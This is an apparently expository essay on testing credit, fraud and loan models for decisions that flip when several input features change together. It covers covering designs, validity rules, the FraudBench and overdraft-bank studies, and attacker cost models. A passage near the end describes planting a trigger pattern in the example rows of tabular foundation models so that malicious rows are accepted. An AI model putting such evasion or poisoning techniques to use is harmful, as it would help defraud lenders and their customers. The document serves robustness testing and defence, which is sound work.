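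The Fano plane shows why this works. If we keep only points 1 to 4, its blocks become {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, plus three single-point blocks that we can ignore. Every pair of remaining points shared a block before the deletion and still does, so the four blocks cover all six pairs.

The remaining blocks have different sizes. If the original geometry has v' points and k' points per block, then keeping v of them leaves blocks with an average size of

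v × k' / v'

Shapira and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the variance. Both values are the same whichever points CoVerD keeps, so CoVerD can estimate how long each possible covering would take without building it.

In one example, CoVerD had to check every set of four pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. It considered 50 coverings, including these two:

| | Covering chosen | Alternative |
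|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Average block size | 34.1 pixels | 41.3 pixels |
| Share of blocks of about this size proven safe | 94% | 66% |
| Predicted time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The alternative has less than half as many blocks, but CoVerD would have had to divide far more of them. The chosen covering came from a geometry with 292,561 points and 12,720 points per block, so its average block size is 784 × 12,720 / 292,561, or about 34.1.

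If every block had exactly 34 pixels, covering every set of four pixels would take at least 337,000 blocks. CoVerD needs fewer because its blocks vary in size, and the larger ones gain more sets than the smaller ones lose. A block of 40 pixels contains about twice as many sets of four as a block of 34.

CoVerD generates the blocks one at a time because storing one of the larger geometries would take 124 gigabytes of memory. Each of the eight GPUs handles every eighth block, so the GPUs need no central list. When a block of 34 pixels failed, CoVerD replaced it with blocks of 28. After a minute of planning, the search took 23.5 minutes and 659,326 runs of GPUPoly, or one run for every 24,000 sets of four pixels. It never had to use the integer program.

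### How far the method reaches

On the images and networks used to test Calzone, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than Calzone at proving an image safe against four-pixel changes and 5.1 times faster for five pixels, but only 1.3 times faster for three. Shapira and colleagues then tried harder cases with five or six pixels on three networks, with a limit of five hours per image. CoVerD finished 73% of them, and some six-pixel proofs took at most 42 minutes.

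The next table shows the average number of GPUPoly runs in successful proofs for a small convolutional network that recognises digits and had been trained to resist attacks:

| Pixels changed | Possible sets | Average GPUPoly runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 9,937 |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 171,848 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 1,730,609 |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 5,856,433 |

From three pixels to six, the number of sets grows by a factor of almost four million, while the number of runs grows by a factor of about 590. This comparison somewhat favors CoVerD, because the averages leave out images on which it timed out or found a flip, and the tests with larger budgets used different images.

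The saving also depends heavily on the network. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, a three-pixel proof took an average of 5.8 million runs, or one for every 31 sets of three pixels. On the digit network, one run covered about 8,000 sets. The colour images have 1,024 pixels, which gives only about twice as many sets as the digit images, so most of the difference must come from how large a block the verifier can prove safe.

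Later work, such as the FocusBranch program described in the last section, has made few-pixel proofs faster. But none of these experiments used tabular data, where the savings may be smaller. A block of 34 pixels is about 4% of a 784-pixel image, so the rest of the image still shows most of the digit. On a loan form with 30 features, a block of ten is a third of the application. If income, debts and employment can all take any value, the decision will often change, and for good reason. Many blocks would fail, and the search would go back to smaller ones. In the worst case, it would check all 435 pairs in addition to the blocks that had failed.

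## Keeping the changed inputs valid

When every feature in a block can take any value, many of the resulting applications are impossible, such as one from a 20-year-old with 15 years in her current job. An attacker can't use a flip on such an input, because no real application looks like that or the lender's system would reject it before it reached the model. A search should therefore look for flips among valid inputs, those that could occur in reality and that the system would accept.

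### Rules for a loan application

| Kind of rule | Example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The loan amount is above 0 | An amount of -500 |
| One of several categories | The term is either 36 or 60 months | Half of each |
| Relation between fields | Amount, interest rate and term determine the instalment | A new term with the old instalment |
| Locked field | The credit bureau supplies the number of past defaults | The applicant sets it to 0 |
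| Derived feature | A program counts the card's payments in the last 24 hours | A higher count without another payment |

Models often take a category in one-hot encoding, which uses one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Switching a card from Visa to Mastercard then changes two columns, so a search that counts columns gives this single change an L0 distance of 2. A gradient attack can also produce an invalid card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard.

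Which fields to lock depends on who or what makes the change. A record with no past defaults is valid, but an applicant can't edit the bureau's data to produce it. A faulty import could produce such a record, so a test for accidental errors should leave the bureau fields unlocked.

### Why discarding invalid results can hide a weakness

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to run the search without them, then discard every altered record that breaks one. This can miss flips that an applicant could easily produce.

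Suppose an applicant asks for 10,000 euros over 36 months at 1% interest a month. With a monthly rate r and a term of t months, the instalment is

amount × r × (1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t - 1)

which comes to 332.14 euros. The model approves her only if the instalment is below 250 euros. Suppose also that she would default on a longer loan too, so approving her would be a mistake.

| Term | Instalment on record | Instalment from formula | Decision | Valid? |
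|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 332.14 | 332.14 | reject | yes |
| 36 months | 240.00 | 332.14 | approve | no |
| 60 months | 332.14 | 222.44 | reject | no |
| 60 months | 240.00 | 222.44 | approve | no |
| 60 months | 222.44 | 222.44 | approve | yes |

A search that changes the term and the instalment separately finds many flips, but the check discards nearly all of them. If the search sets the term to 60 months and draws an instalment at random between 200 and 400 euros, to the cent, it has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing the valid one. The tester may well report no valid flips, even though an applicant can produce one just by choosing a different term on the form.

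Ticking that box changes two of the model's features, so a budget of one feature would also exclude it. For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to count the fields a person changes than the features that change as a result.

Discarding invalid records is safe if the search tests every combination, because it then tests every valid one. If the search is incomplete, finding few valid flips may only mean that it rarely produces valid records.

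### Repairing records during the search

A search can instead repair each altered record before continuing. In the example, it would change the term to 60 months, overwrite the instalment with 222.44 and find the flip immediately. For simple rules, a repair moves an invalid value to the nearest allowed one. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) uses this approach to keep values within their valid ranges, and also blocks changes to categories that an attacker can't alter.

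Repairs take more work to set up than checks. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), a study of synthetic data, points out that a check finds a violation without specifying how to fix it. For a repair, someone has to decide, for example, that the instalment should follow from the term and not the term from the instalment.

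Repairing a record to satisfy one rule can also make it break another. Suppose a second rule requires the applicant's total monthly debt payments to be at least as large as this instalment. An altered record with total payments of 300 euros and an instalment of 240 euros satisfies that rule, but correcting the instalment to 332.14 euros breaks it. The study of artificial data avoids this problem by repairing equations first, then keeping the fields in them fixed while it repairs inequalities. In this example, that method would correct the instalment and then raise the total payments to match.

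A related approach lets the search break rules but penalises each violation. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds these penalties to the quantity that the attack minimises, with separate weights for different rules. This makes a repair procedure unnecessary, but the search can still end with an invalid record if the penalties are too weak.

### Giving the rules to a solver

The integer programs described earlier can include many rules as extra conditions. If visa, mastercard and amex are yes/no variables for the card company, the condition visa + mastercard + amex = 1 allows exactly one of them. The program locks a field by fixing its variable at the original value. If the solver proves that no flip exists, the proof covers every valid input the program allows, whereas a search with repairs can miss some of these inputs.

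The instalment formula isn't linear, because it multiplies the amount by a factor that depends on the rate and term. But if the rate is fixed at 1% a month and the term can only be 36 or 60 months, the program can use a separate linear condition for each term. The instalment is about 3.32% of the amount for 36 months and 2.22% for 60.

Solvers can also repair records. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that learns from a dataset which combinations of values never occur together. It enforces data types during the search and, when necessary, uses a logic solver to make an invalid record follow the learned rules. In tests on three datasets, it produced valid flips more often and with smaller changes than several other attacks, including the evolutionary search MOEVA. However, a combination may be missing from the data by chance. If no past customer over 70 took out a 60-month loan, the attack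 may rule out such loans, although a new customer could apply for one.

### The same attack under different rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the choice between filtering and repair affects the results. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Columns after encoding | Fraud or default | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card fraud | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | None |
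| IEEE-CIS, online payment fraud | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% | One value per category, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club, loan default | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20% | Instalment formula, inequalities, one loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% | One value per category, ranges |

CCFD consists largely of anonymised mixtures of the original fields, so it has no meaningful rules to break. It served as a control.

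The models were a neural network with two hidden layers, boosted trees, and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack was ten iterations of CAPGD, the gradient attack described earlier. It could change each feature by up to 0.1 on the model's input scale, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numeric features. Because CAPGD needs gradients, the main comparison covers only the neural network. For the other models, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores, and ran a partial check with an attack that needs only the model's decisions.

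They evaluated the models under three protocols, the last of which has two versions:

- **No rules (A).** The attack runs freely, and every result counts.
- **Filtering (B).** The attack is the same, but a check then discards invalid records.
- **Repair (C1).** After each step, the program restores some of the rules. On Lending Club data, it recalculates the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest value in each category to 1 and the others to 0.
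- **Repair with locked fields (C2).** The attack also can't change fields beyond the attacker's control. A borrower can change the loan amount, income, purpose or term, for example, but not the credit bureau's records.

The next table shows the number of valid flips on the neural network, averaged over three runs with different random seeds:

| Dataset | Filtering | Repair | Repair with locked fields |
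|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On CCFD, the attack produced no flips with or without filtering.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how well the model ranked defaults above repaid loans, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.2 on the Lending Club data. The network scored 0.308 with no attack and 0.105 under the attack without rules. Filtering raised the score to 0.306, which makes the model look almost unaffected. With repair and locked fields, the score was again 0.105, so valid changes lowered it as much as invalid ones.

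Locking fields increased the number of valid flips on this dataset. With repair alone, 73% of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. With locking, the total was almost the same, but every flip was valid. The locks probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair didn't cover, such as the rule that an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

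On IEEE-CIS, locking fields removed most of the valid flips, and the model scored 0.412 under attack, close to its 0.433 without one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the effect of locking depends on how much the model relies on fields the attacker can change.

Filtering also changed which model looked most robust. Under Square Attack without rules, the neural network did best on IEEE-CIS, scoring 0.109 against 0.037 for the boosted trees. After filtering, the trees scored 0.548 and the network 0.432. But on all three datasets with rules, the network's filtered scores were within 0.003 of its scores without an attack, so the filtered ranking may mainly reflect accuracy on ordinary records.

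Adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, raised the network's Lending Club score under the strictest protocol from 0.105 to 0.316. Limiting extreme input values had no effect there. The training used the same type of attack as the test, so the improvement may be smaller against other attacks.

### What limits the FraudBench results

To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues used a random 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. The Lending Club test set therefore had about 26,800 records, and the 2,832 valid flips were roughly 11% of them. The CCFD test set had only about ten frauds, so its scores varied widely between runs. A network trained on all the data might be easier or harder to flip. The small sample matters less when comparing filtering with repair, because both used the same trained network in each run.

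The change limit is a bigger problem for studying combinations of a few features, because a flip may involve small changes to dozens of features, as in the earlier tests of CAPGD. The limit also rules out any change of category on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, because each column can move by only 0.1 and the repair then restores the original category. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when a fraudster switches to another type of card.

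The repair also comes after the step that enforces the limit, so a recalculated instalment can end up slightly outside it. The researchers didn't run the repair protocols on boosted trees, which are common in credit and fraud modelling, so the resistance of boosted trees to valid changes remains untested.

### When one change alters many features

Fraud models also use engineered features, which a program calculates from raw data about many payments. One example is the number of payments with the same card in the last 24 hours. If a search simply raises that count from 5 to 12, the result doesn't correspond to any change in the current payment. The fraudster would need other payments to fall within the 24 hours, and these would change other features too.

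*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Romano and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that searches over the raw data instead. After each change, the method updates the engineered features before running the model.

Some updates are simple arithmetic. If a card's payments in the last hour add up to 1,200 and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Ratios and averages based on that total also change. If the fraudster uses a new card, its payment count resets to 1. When every detail of the card changes, the method copies the details of another card in the data, which avoids impossible combinations of details. It also changes latitude and longitude together. It chooses only areas with enough real payments, which rules out places like the middle of the ocean.

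Changing the time of a payment is harder because it changes which payments fall within each time window. Recalculating every window during a search would be slow, so the method estimates the new values. For large groups, such as all payments to one shop in a month, it looks up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's payments, it uses a model trained on payments moved by between one minute and one week. Melo and colleagues dropped the features that were estimated badly, and this did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance.

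The search limits the attacker's total cost instead of the number of features. The costs, based on interviews with experts, are only illustrative:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card with otherwise identical details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Switching to a different card counts as one action, even though it can change dozens of engineered features. With a limit of 30, the attacker can't change cards.

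Melo and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, using about 34 million online payments with roughly 250 engineered features. A random search with 500 attempts per payment succeeded on about 20% to 80% of the fraudulent payments it attacked, depending on the cost limit. Greedy search did better at nearly every limit. Moderate attacks reduced the model's ability to detect fraud at a low false-alarm rate by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented these large losses but reduced performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%.

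The dataset is private, so outsiders can't check the results. When an attack changes the time of a payment, the flip depends partly on estimated features, and recalculating them exactly could reverse it. A company could check this by recalculating all the features for only the flips it finds, which would take much less work than recalculating them throughout the search.

### How plausible the changed records are

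A record can follow every written rule and still look suspicious. For example, a large loan and a low income may each be common but rarely occur together. TabAttackBench (He et al.) measures how unusual a record is using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, and counts records beyond a statistical threshold as outliers.

They ran five gradient attacks on four models and 11 datasets. FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the largest change to any one feature, while DeepFool and C&W try to keep the overall change small. The next table shows the share of altered records that were outliers on the three datasets with categories:

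| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS criminal records | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity prices | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

C&W often failed to flip the decision, and He and colleagues judged DeepFool the best compromise. None of the attacks is designed to minimize the number of features changed. On the datasets with only numeric features, FGSM, BIM and PGD usually changed 80% to 100% of the features.

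Outlier rates don't show whether a record is valid, because an instalment that is wrong by five euros can look statistically normal and a real customer can be unusual. In these tests, PGD changed about half of the 99 category columns in the income data, but switching all eight categories would change only 16, so many of its records must contain impossible category values.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that gives less weight to changed decisions on unrealistic records. Silva and colleagues tested it on a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical features. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the model's decisions on 1,000 records, but it put values as high as 247,739 in category columns that allow only 0 or 1. AURORA's adjustment reduced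 the attack's success rate to 0.12%. When they repaired the records at the end of the same attack, it changed 42.9% of the decisions, and the adjustment did not affect that figure.

The tool also gives each model a robustness score from 0 to 100:

| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions, without rules | 83 | 73 |
| Versions suited to tabular data | 65 | 13 |

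The attacks without rules produced mostly unrealistic records, so the adjustment removed nearly all of their effect and the model appeared robust. The much lower score of 13 came mainly from A2PM, an attack that followed the rules and changed 89.2% of the decisions. Like the filtering in FraudBench, the adjustment discounts invalid flips but can't account for valid ones that an attack never produced.

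These results come from one dataset and a model with only four features. AURORA also checks each category separately, so it would accept a network protocol paired with a connection state that the protocol can't have.

### A rule that rejects almost every card

Mistakes in the rules can also make a model look safer than it is. Robust Intelligence's *Adversarial Attacks*, a documentation page for a model-testing library, shows users how to write a function that tells an attack which records are valid. The example is meant to require that every American Express card is a credit card. But the function returns "valid" only if the card is from American Express and is also a credit card, so it rejects cards from every other company:

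| Card | Intended result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| American Express credit | valid | valid |
| American Express debit | invalid | invalid |
| Visa credit | valid | invalid |
| Visa debit | valid | invalid |

The correct rule accepts a card if it is from another company or if it is a credit card:

`return x['Card_company'] != 'american express' or x['Card_type'] == 'credit'`

In an integer program, the same rule is amex ≤ credit, where both variables are 0 or 1.

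The faulty rule could hide successful attacks such as the sample one on the same page. In that example, the payment uses a Visa debit card, and the attack raises a field called Count_1 from 1 to 4,161. This increases the fraud score from 0.01 to 0.69, past the target of 0.5. The faulty rule would reject the altered record because of the card, even though the attack didn't change the card. The card rule doesn't address whether anyone could really produce a count of 4,161.

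With this function, an attack on a Visa payment could succeed only if it also switched the payment to an American Express credit card. If that switch is impossible or prevents the flip, the test reports no valid flips, just as it would for a robust model. An exact solver using the same rule could prove that no valid flip exists. The proof would be correct for the rule as written, but it wouldn't apply to most real customers.

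Testers can catch this kind of mistake by running the rules on genuine records before the search. The faulty function would reject every Visa customer in the data, which would make the error obvious. Testers should also try a few impossible records, such as one with an American Express debit card, to find rules that are too loose. If the rules were learned from data, the genuine records should be ones the learning program hasn't used, since the rules will already fit the others.

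## What multi-feature tests show about a deployed model's risk

Once the rules for valid inputs are right, a test of a deployed model produces a list of feature changes that could really happen and that flip its prediction. Estimating risk from that list requires knowing how thorough the search was and how likely a person or a fault is to make those changes.

### What to report

Suppose a lender tests its credit model on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejected. For budgets of one and two changes, it tests every valid combination. For three changes, it runs an exact solver with a time limit. The results might look like this:

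| Change budget | Flip found | Proved to have no flip | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 960 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 890 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 620 | 200 |

With three changes, between 18% and 38% of the applicants have a flip, depending on how many of the 200 whose searches timed out have one. If the lender left those 200 out, it would report 180 out of 800, or 22.5%. That figure is right only if flips are as common among them as among the other applicants.

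A whole test can also time out. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tried the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues on a public credit dataset with simple validity rules. After 20 hours it had produced no valid flips. This shows that the method was too slow in that setup, but not that the model was robust.

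The lender should also report the smallest number of changes that flipped each decision. In the table, 40 applicants need one change, 70 need two and 70 need three. These minimums are exact because the lender had ruled out every smaller combination. An approximate search would give only upper limits.

The upper limit is often close to the true minimum, but not always. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) compared a greedy search with an exact one on models for tabular data. Flips found by the greedy search cost the same as the cheapest possible flip in the median case, 1.8 times as much on average, and more than 100 times as much in a few cases.

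The average number of changes per successful flip can make an improved model look easier to attack. The 180 flips in the table average 2.2 changes. If retraining removed all those with two or three changes, only 40 applicants could still flip the decision, but the average would fall to 1. Reporting the share of all applicants who can flip the decision at each budget avoids this problem.

The features and pairs that recur across flips can suggest what to fix. If stated income appears in 80 of the 180 flips, the lender could start checking payslips. This might block fewer than 80 flips, because some applicants may have another combination that works. The lender can find out how many it would block by locking income and running the search again. Which features recur also depends on the search method, since greedy search favours features that have an effect on their own. Before counting, the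 tester should undo any changes that aren't needed for the flip.

Test results should include the values and rules that the test allowed, the number of model evaluations per applicant, the time limit and the number of repeated runs. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low flip rate only reflects a short search.

### What a test without flips shows

Suppose an approximate search runs on 300 randomly chosen applicants and flips none of them. If it succeeds on a share p of all applicants, the chance of no success in 300 attempts is

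(1 - p)^300

This equals 5% when p is about 1%. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that this search would flip the model's decision for at most about 1% of its applicants.

More than 1% of applicants could have a flip, because the 1% limit applies only to the search's success rate. That rate is the share of applicants with a flip multiplied by the share of those flips that the search detects. Under the limit, up to about 1.1% of applicants could have a flip if the search detects nine in ten, and up to 10% if it detects one in ten. In the loan model from the first section, greedy search stops before it finds the pair a and b, so it would report no flips for 300 applicants with zeros for all four features, although all of them have one.

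A tester can estimate the detection rate by running the approximate search on applicants whose flips are known. If the search detects 150 of the 180 flips in the table above, its rate is about 83% on cases the solver finished. The 200 timeouts may include flips that are harder to detect.

Even a low rate can leave an attacker many targets. If 0.5% of a bank's million customers have a flip, that is 5,000 accounts, and an attacker needs to identify only one. The 1% limit also applies only to the group the lender sampled. A test on last year's applicants may be a poor guide to the rate among customers in a new market.

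### A bank's overdraft system

Ghamizi and colleagues tested a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses to decide whether customers may overdraw their accounts. It is a random forest of 500 trees, each with a maximum depth of eight, and had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. The model approves some requests automatically and sends the rest to an employee with a suggestion to reject them. An attacker who changes a rejection to an approval therefore also avoids the human check.

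The model uses 46 features, and the researchers assumed an attacker could alter 16 of them. The other 30 included totals built up over time and the bank's rating of the customer's risk. The researchers started from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. They used CoEvA2, an evolutionary search method and forerunner of MOEVA. CoEvA2 favors altered requests that flip the decision, follow the rules, stay close to the original and increase the amount requested.

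The next table shows the share of the 4,000 requests for which each method succeeded. The last column counts only valid flips with an overdraft above 1,000 currency units, the smallest amount that the researchers considered relevant:

| Search | Any flip | Valid flip | Valid flip above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack adapted to the rules | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolutionary search that rewards only following the rules | 57.2% | 0% | 0% |
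| CoEvA2 | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| CoEvA2 without the reward for larger amounts | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |

The same model could thus have a flip rate of 57%, 17%, 8% or zero, depending on the search and on what counts as a success. FraudBench later found a similar gap between valid and invalid flips. The 8.45% rate matters most to the bank because those flips could cost it a significant amount of money. This rate is a lower limit on the share of requests with such a flip, since a different search might find more.

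The study also reports more than 13,000 valid altered requests, but this total is a poor measure of the risk. CoEvA2 keeps a population of 40 altered requests for each original, and 8.45% of the 4,000 originals is 338, so 338 times 40 gives about 13,500. A larger population would probably have produced a larger total without making the bank any less safe.

The search was also more thorough than most attackers could manage. It ran for 10,000 generations per request and took about 24 days for all 4,000 requests, or nearly nine minutes each. It used the model's probabilities, which a customer wouldn't normally see. But an attacker with a copy of the model could see them and would have time to run the search.

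Ghamizi and colleagues don't report how many features changed in each flip. CoEvA2 starts by giving random values to all 16 alterable features, so many flips probably involved changes to most of them. The study therefore shows that changing several features together can get past a real bank's model, but not whether two or three changes are enough.

### What an attack costs and earns

A flip is a greater threat if someone can profit from it. Kireev and colleagues subtract the cost of the changes from what the attacker would gain, and count an attack as worthwhile only if the result reaches a chosen minimum. A fraudster who spends $30 on changes to get a $200 payment through makes $170, but would lose $10 by making the same changes for a $20 payment.

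They tested logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network on several datasets. One contains online payments, for which the attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. Another contains Twitter accounts, for which the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets to disguise a bot. These are the average success rates of their greedy search over the three models:

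| Limit on the attacker's spending | Online payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 87.0% |
| No more than the gain | 56.2% | 21.6% |

The bot detectors look more vulnerable than the fraud detectors when attackers have no spending limit. They look much less vulnerable once an attack has to pay for itself, because most of the successful attacks on them cost more than the researchers assumed a disguised bot was worth.

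The payment results also concern small combinations, because only three features could change. Beam search, keeping 10 or 100 partial combinations, had the same success rate as greedy search to the nearest percentage point. This suggests that few of the flips depended on features that have no effect until they change together. Such combinations have more opportunity to occur when dozens of features can change.

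All these results depend on the assumed costs and gains. If a lender thinks a forged payslip costs 500 euros when it costs 50, it may dismiss attacks that would be profitable. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend using a lower limit on the attacker's costs. A model that withstands attacks at that limit also withstands them at higher costs.

In the home-loan test, the average profit per successful attack was between $400,000 and $600,000. But the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features independently of each other, including the time of the loan appointment. A real applicant would probably have far less freedom to change them.

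The study also measured what a company would lose by ignoring every feature that the attacker can change, which prevents these attacks whatever the budget:

| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without alterable features |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the features barely worsens the bot detector's performance, so there is little reason to keep them. Removing them from the home loan model leaves it only slightly better than guessing, which scores 50%, so the lender would have to verify those features or accept some of the risk.

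### When fields fail together

Accidental changes have no cost or profit, so their importance depends on how often they happen. The first section compared two causes of mistaken approvals in the loan model, where a and b are each wrong in 1% of applications: independent errors and errors that always coincide. The next table adds a case in between, again for applications in which all four features should be 0:

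| Cause of the errors | Both fields wrong | Per million such applications |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 0.01% | 100 |
| One shared source causes a tenth of each field's errors | 0.11% | about 1,080 |
| One shared source causes all the errors | 1% | 10,000 |

In the second row, the shared source fails in 0.1% of applications, and each field also fails separately in about 0.9%. The two separate errors coincide in about 0.008% of applications. The shared source therefore causes a tenth of the errors in each field but more than 90% of the cases where both fields are wrong. A monitoring system that counts errors field by field would show a 1% error rate in all three rows.

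The difference between independent and shared errors grows with the number of fields. Three fields with independent 1% error rates are all wrong in one application in a million, but in one in 100 if they share a source that causes all their errors.

Tests that change only a few features can miss this kind of failure. If one credit bureau supplies eight fields and its connection breaks, all eight may become zero at once, and a test of up to three changes would not include that case. For accidental errors, it makes more sense to count each data source as one unit and test the ways it can fail, such as sending zeros, blanks or last month's values.

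Checking every single failure and every pair of failures in a model's data sources can take few tests. The overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas draws on about a dozen sources. With 12 sources and three kinds of failure each, there are 36 single failures and 594 pairs of failures in different sources. Testing all 630 on each of 4,000 requests takes about 2.5 million evaluations, or roughly four minutes at 10,000 a second. The bank could then use its incident records to find how often each failure occurs.

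Smaller errors can also reinforce each other. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, measured this in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They trained three models to predict whether credit card customers in Taiwan would default, then altered each customer's numeric features 100 times with random noise, usually by about 5% of a feature's standard deviation. The noise was independent across features in one version and followed the correlations in the data in the other, so that bills from neighbouring months tended to rise or fall together.

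The next table shows how far the noise moved each model's output on average:

| Model | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.378 | 0.422 | 12% |
| Boosted trees | 0.456 | 0.521 | 14% |
| Neural network | 0.426 | 0.499 | 17% |

When two bills both raise the predicted risk, correlated errors change the score more than independent errors, which sometimes cancel out. If each bill has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the model adds the bills together, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1.4 when the noise is independent and 2 when the errors always move together. If the two features had opposite effects on the score, correlated errors would change it less than independent ones.

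The ranking of the models depended on which features changed. When only the numeric features changed by this amount, the boosted trees' output changed most. When sex, education and marital status changed too, the neural network's output changed most because it relied more on those features.

The study measures how far the model's output moves on average, not whether its decisions flip. The output can move very little on average and still reverse the decision for customers near the threshold. Every numeric feature received noise, so the results don't show which pairs or triples matter. Prakash R and colleagues note that recording each customer's largest movement instead of the average would be closer to a search for flips. That test would still cover only 100 random attempts.

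### Searched changes and random noise

A model whose predictions flip easily under attack may or may not be stable under ordinary errors. A tester can check by comparing the effects of an adversarial search with those of random noise of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for boosted trees and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many tables, then classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled example rows supplied at the time of use.

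The models had to detect attacks in two datasets of computer network traffic, and all of them were more than 99% accurate on unaltered rows. When every feature could change by up to half its standard deviation, the search flipped 64.7% of the boosted trees' correct decisions on one dataset, and random noise within the same limit flipped 26.1%. Most of the search's flips therefore required deliberately chosen changes, but random changes of that size also caused many errors.

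On the other dataset, TabICL's weakness to adversarial search became general fragility as the limit rose. At a limit of 0.05, the search flipped 35 percentage points more decisions than the noise did. At 0.5, the difference was less than one point, so an attacker gained almost nothing by searching. Reporting only the search's success rate at 0.5 would have made general fragility look like a weakness to adversarial search.

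These experiments changed 75 or 114 features together and didn't enforce rules for valid network traffic, so they don't measure the risk from a few valid changes. Comparing the search's flip rate with that of random combinations of the same size would work just as well with a limit of two or three features.

Foundation models have another weakness that a test of the input would probably miss. Nassiri and colleagues planted an unusual pattern of feature values in ten of the 2,000 example rows and labelled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then accepted 96% of malicious rows that carried the same pattern, and TabICL accepted 99.7%, although neither model's weights had changed. A company that uses such a model should therefore protect its example rows and repeat its tests when it replaces them.

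Financial studies sometimes express attack results in money. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* describes an attack on a neural network that predicts loan defaults. The attack slightly changed many features together. It reduced how often the network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid, from 73.5% to 65.8%. The expected loss on the loans rose by about 5%.

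The expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the size of the loan and the share of it the lender would lose. If the probabilities come from the attacked model, as they appear to, the 5% is a change in the lender's estimate, not in the number of customers who default. The 5% also applies only if every application is altered. If only 1% of applications were altered and these were otherwise typical, the total expected loss would rise by about 0.05%. The study has a single author, doesn't name its dataset and includes a placeholder in its reference list, so its figures are weak evidence.

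### Retraining on the flips that a test found

A company can use the flips it finds for adversarial training. Ghamizi and colleagues did this with 4,000 altered overdraft requests. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 requests it had not used before and found no valid flips. By the same calculation as before, this search would probably succeed on fewer than 0.1% of such requests.

That is a large improvement over 8.45%, but only for the search that supplied the training examples. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* compares several attacks on loan models, all limited to fields an applicant can change. Training against one gradient attack also protected the models against similar attacks, but did little against random corruption. Training against a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results.

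Ghamizi and colleagues also don't report how retraining affected ordinary requests. A model that rejects more customers would be harder to trick into an approval, but it would be less useful. They suggest running the retrained model alongside the old one and flagging as suspicious any request that the old one approves and the retrained one rejects.

Training a model to resist one kind of attacker can make it more vulnerable to another. Kireev and colleagues trained home-loan models to resist attackers with a fixed budget. Attackers who chose their spending based on the expected gain sometimes made more profit from these models than from the original ones.

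The sample attack in Robust Intelligence's documentation, which raises Count_1 to 4,161, also shows how a retraining result can look stronger than it is. The attack would block a genuine payment, which a fraudster has little reason to want, but a faulty counter could do the same by accident.

The documentation describes how to attack ten payments, add the results to the training data and retrain the model. In a separate test that changes only Count_1 on ten payments, the average change in the score fell from 0.191 before retraining to 0.026 after it. The new average is below the warning level of 0.05, so the new model passed.

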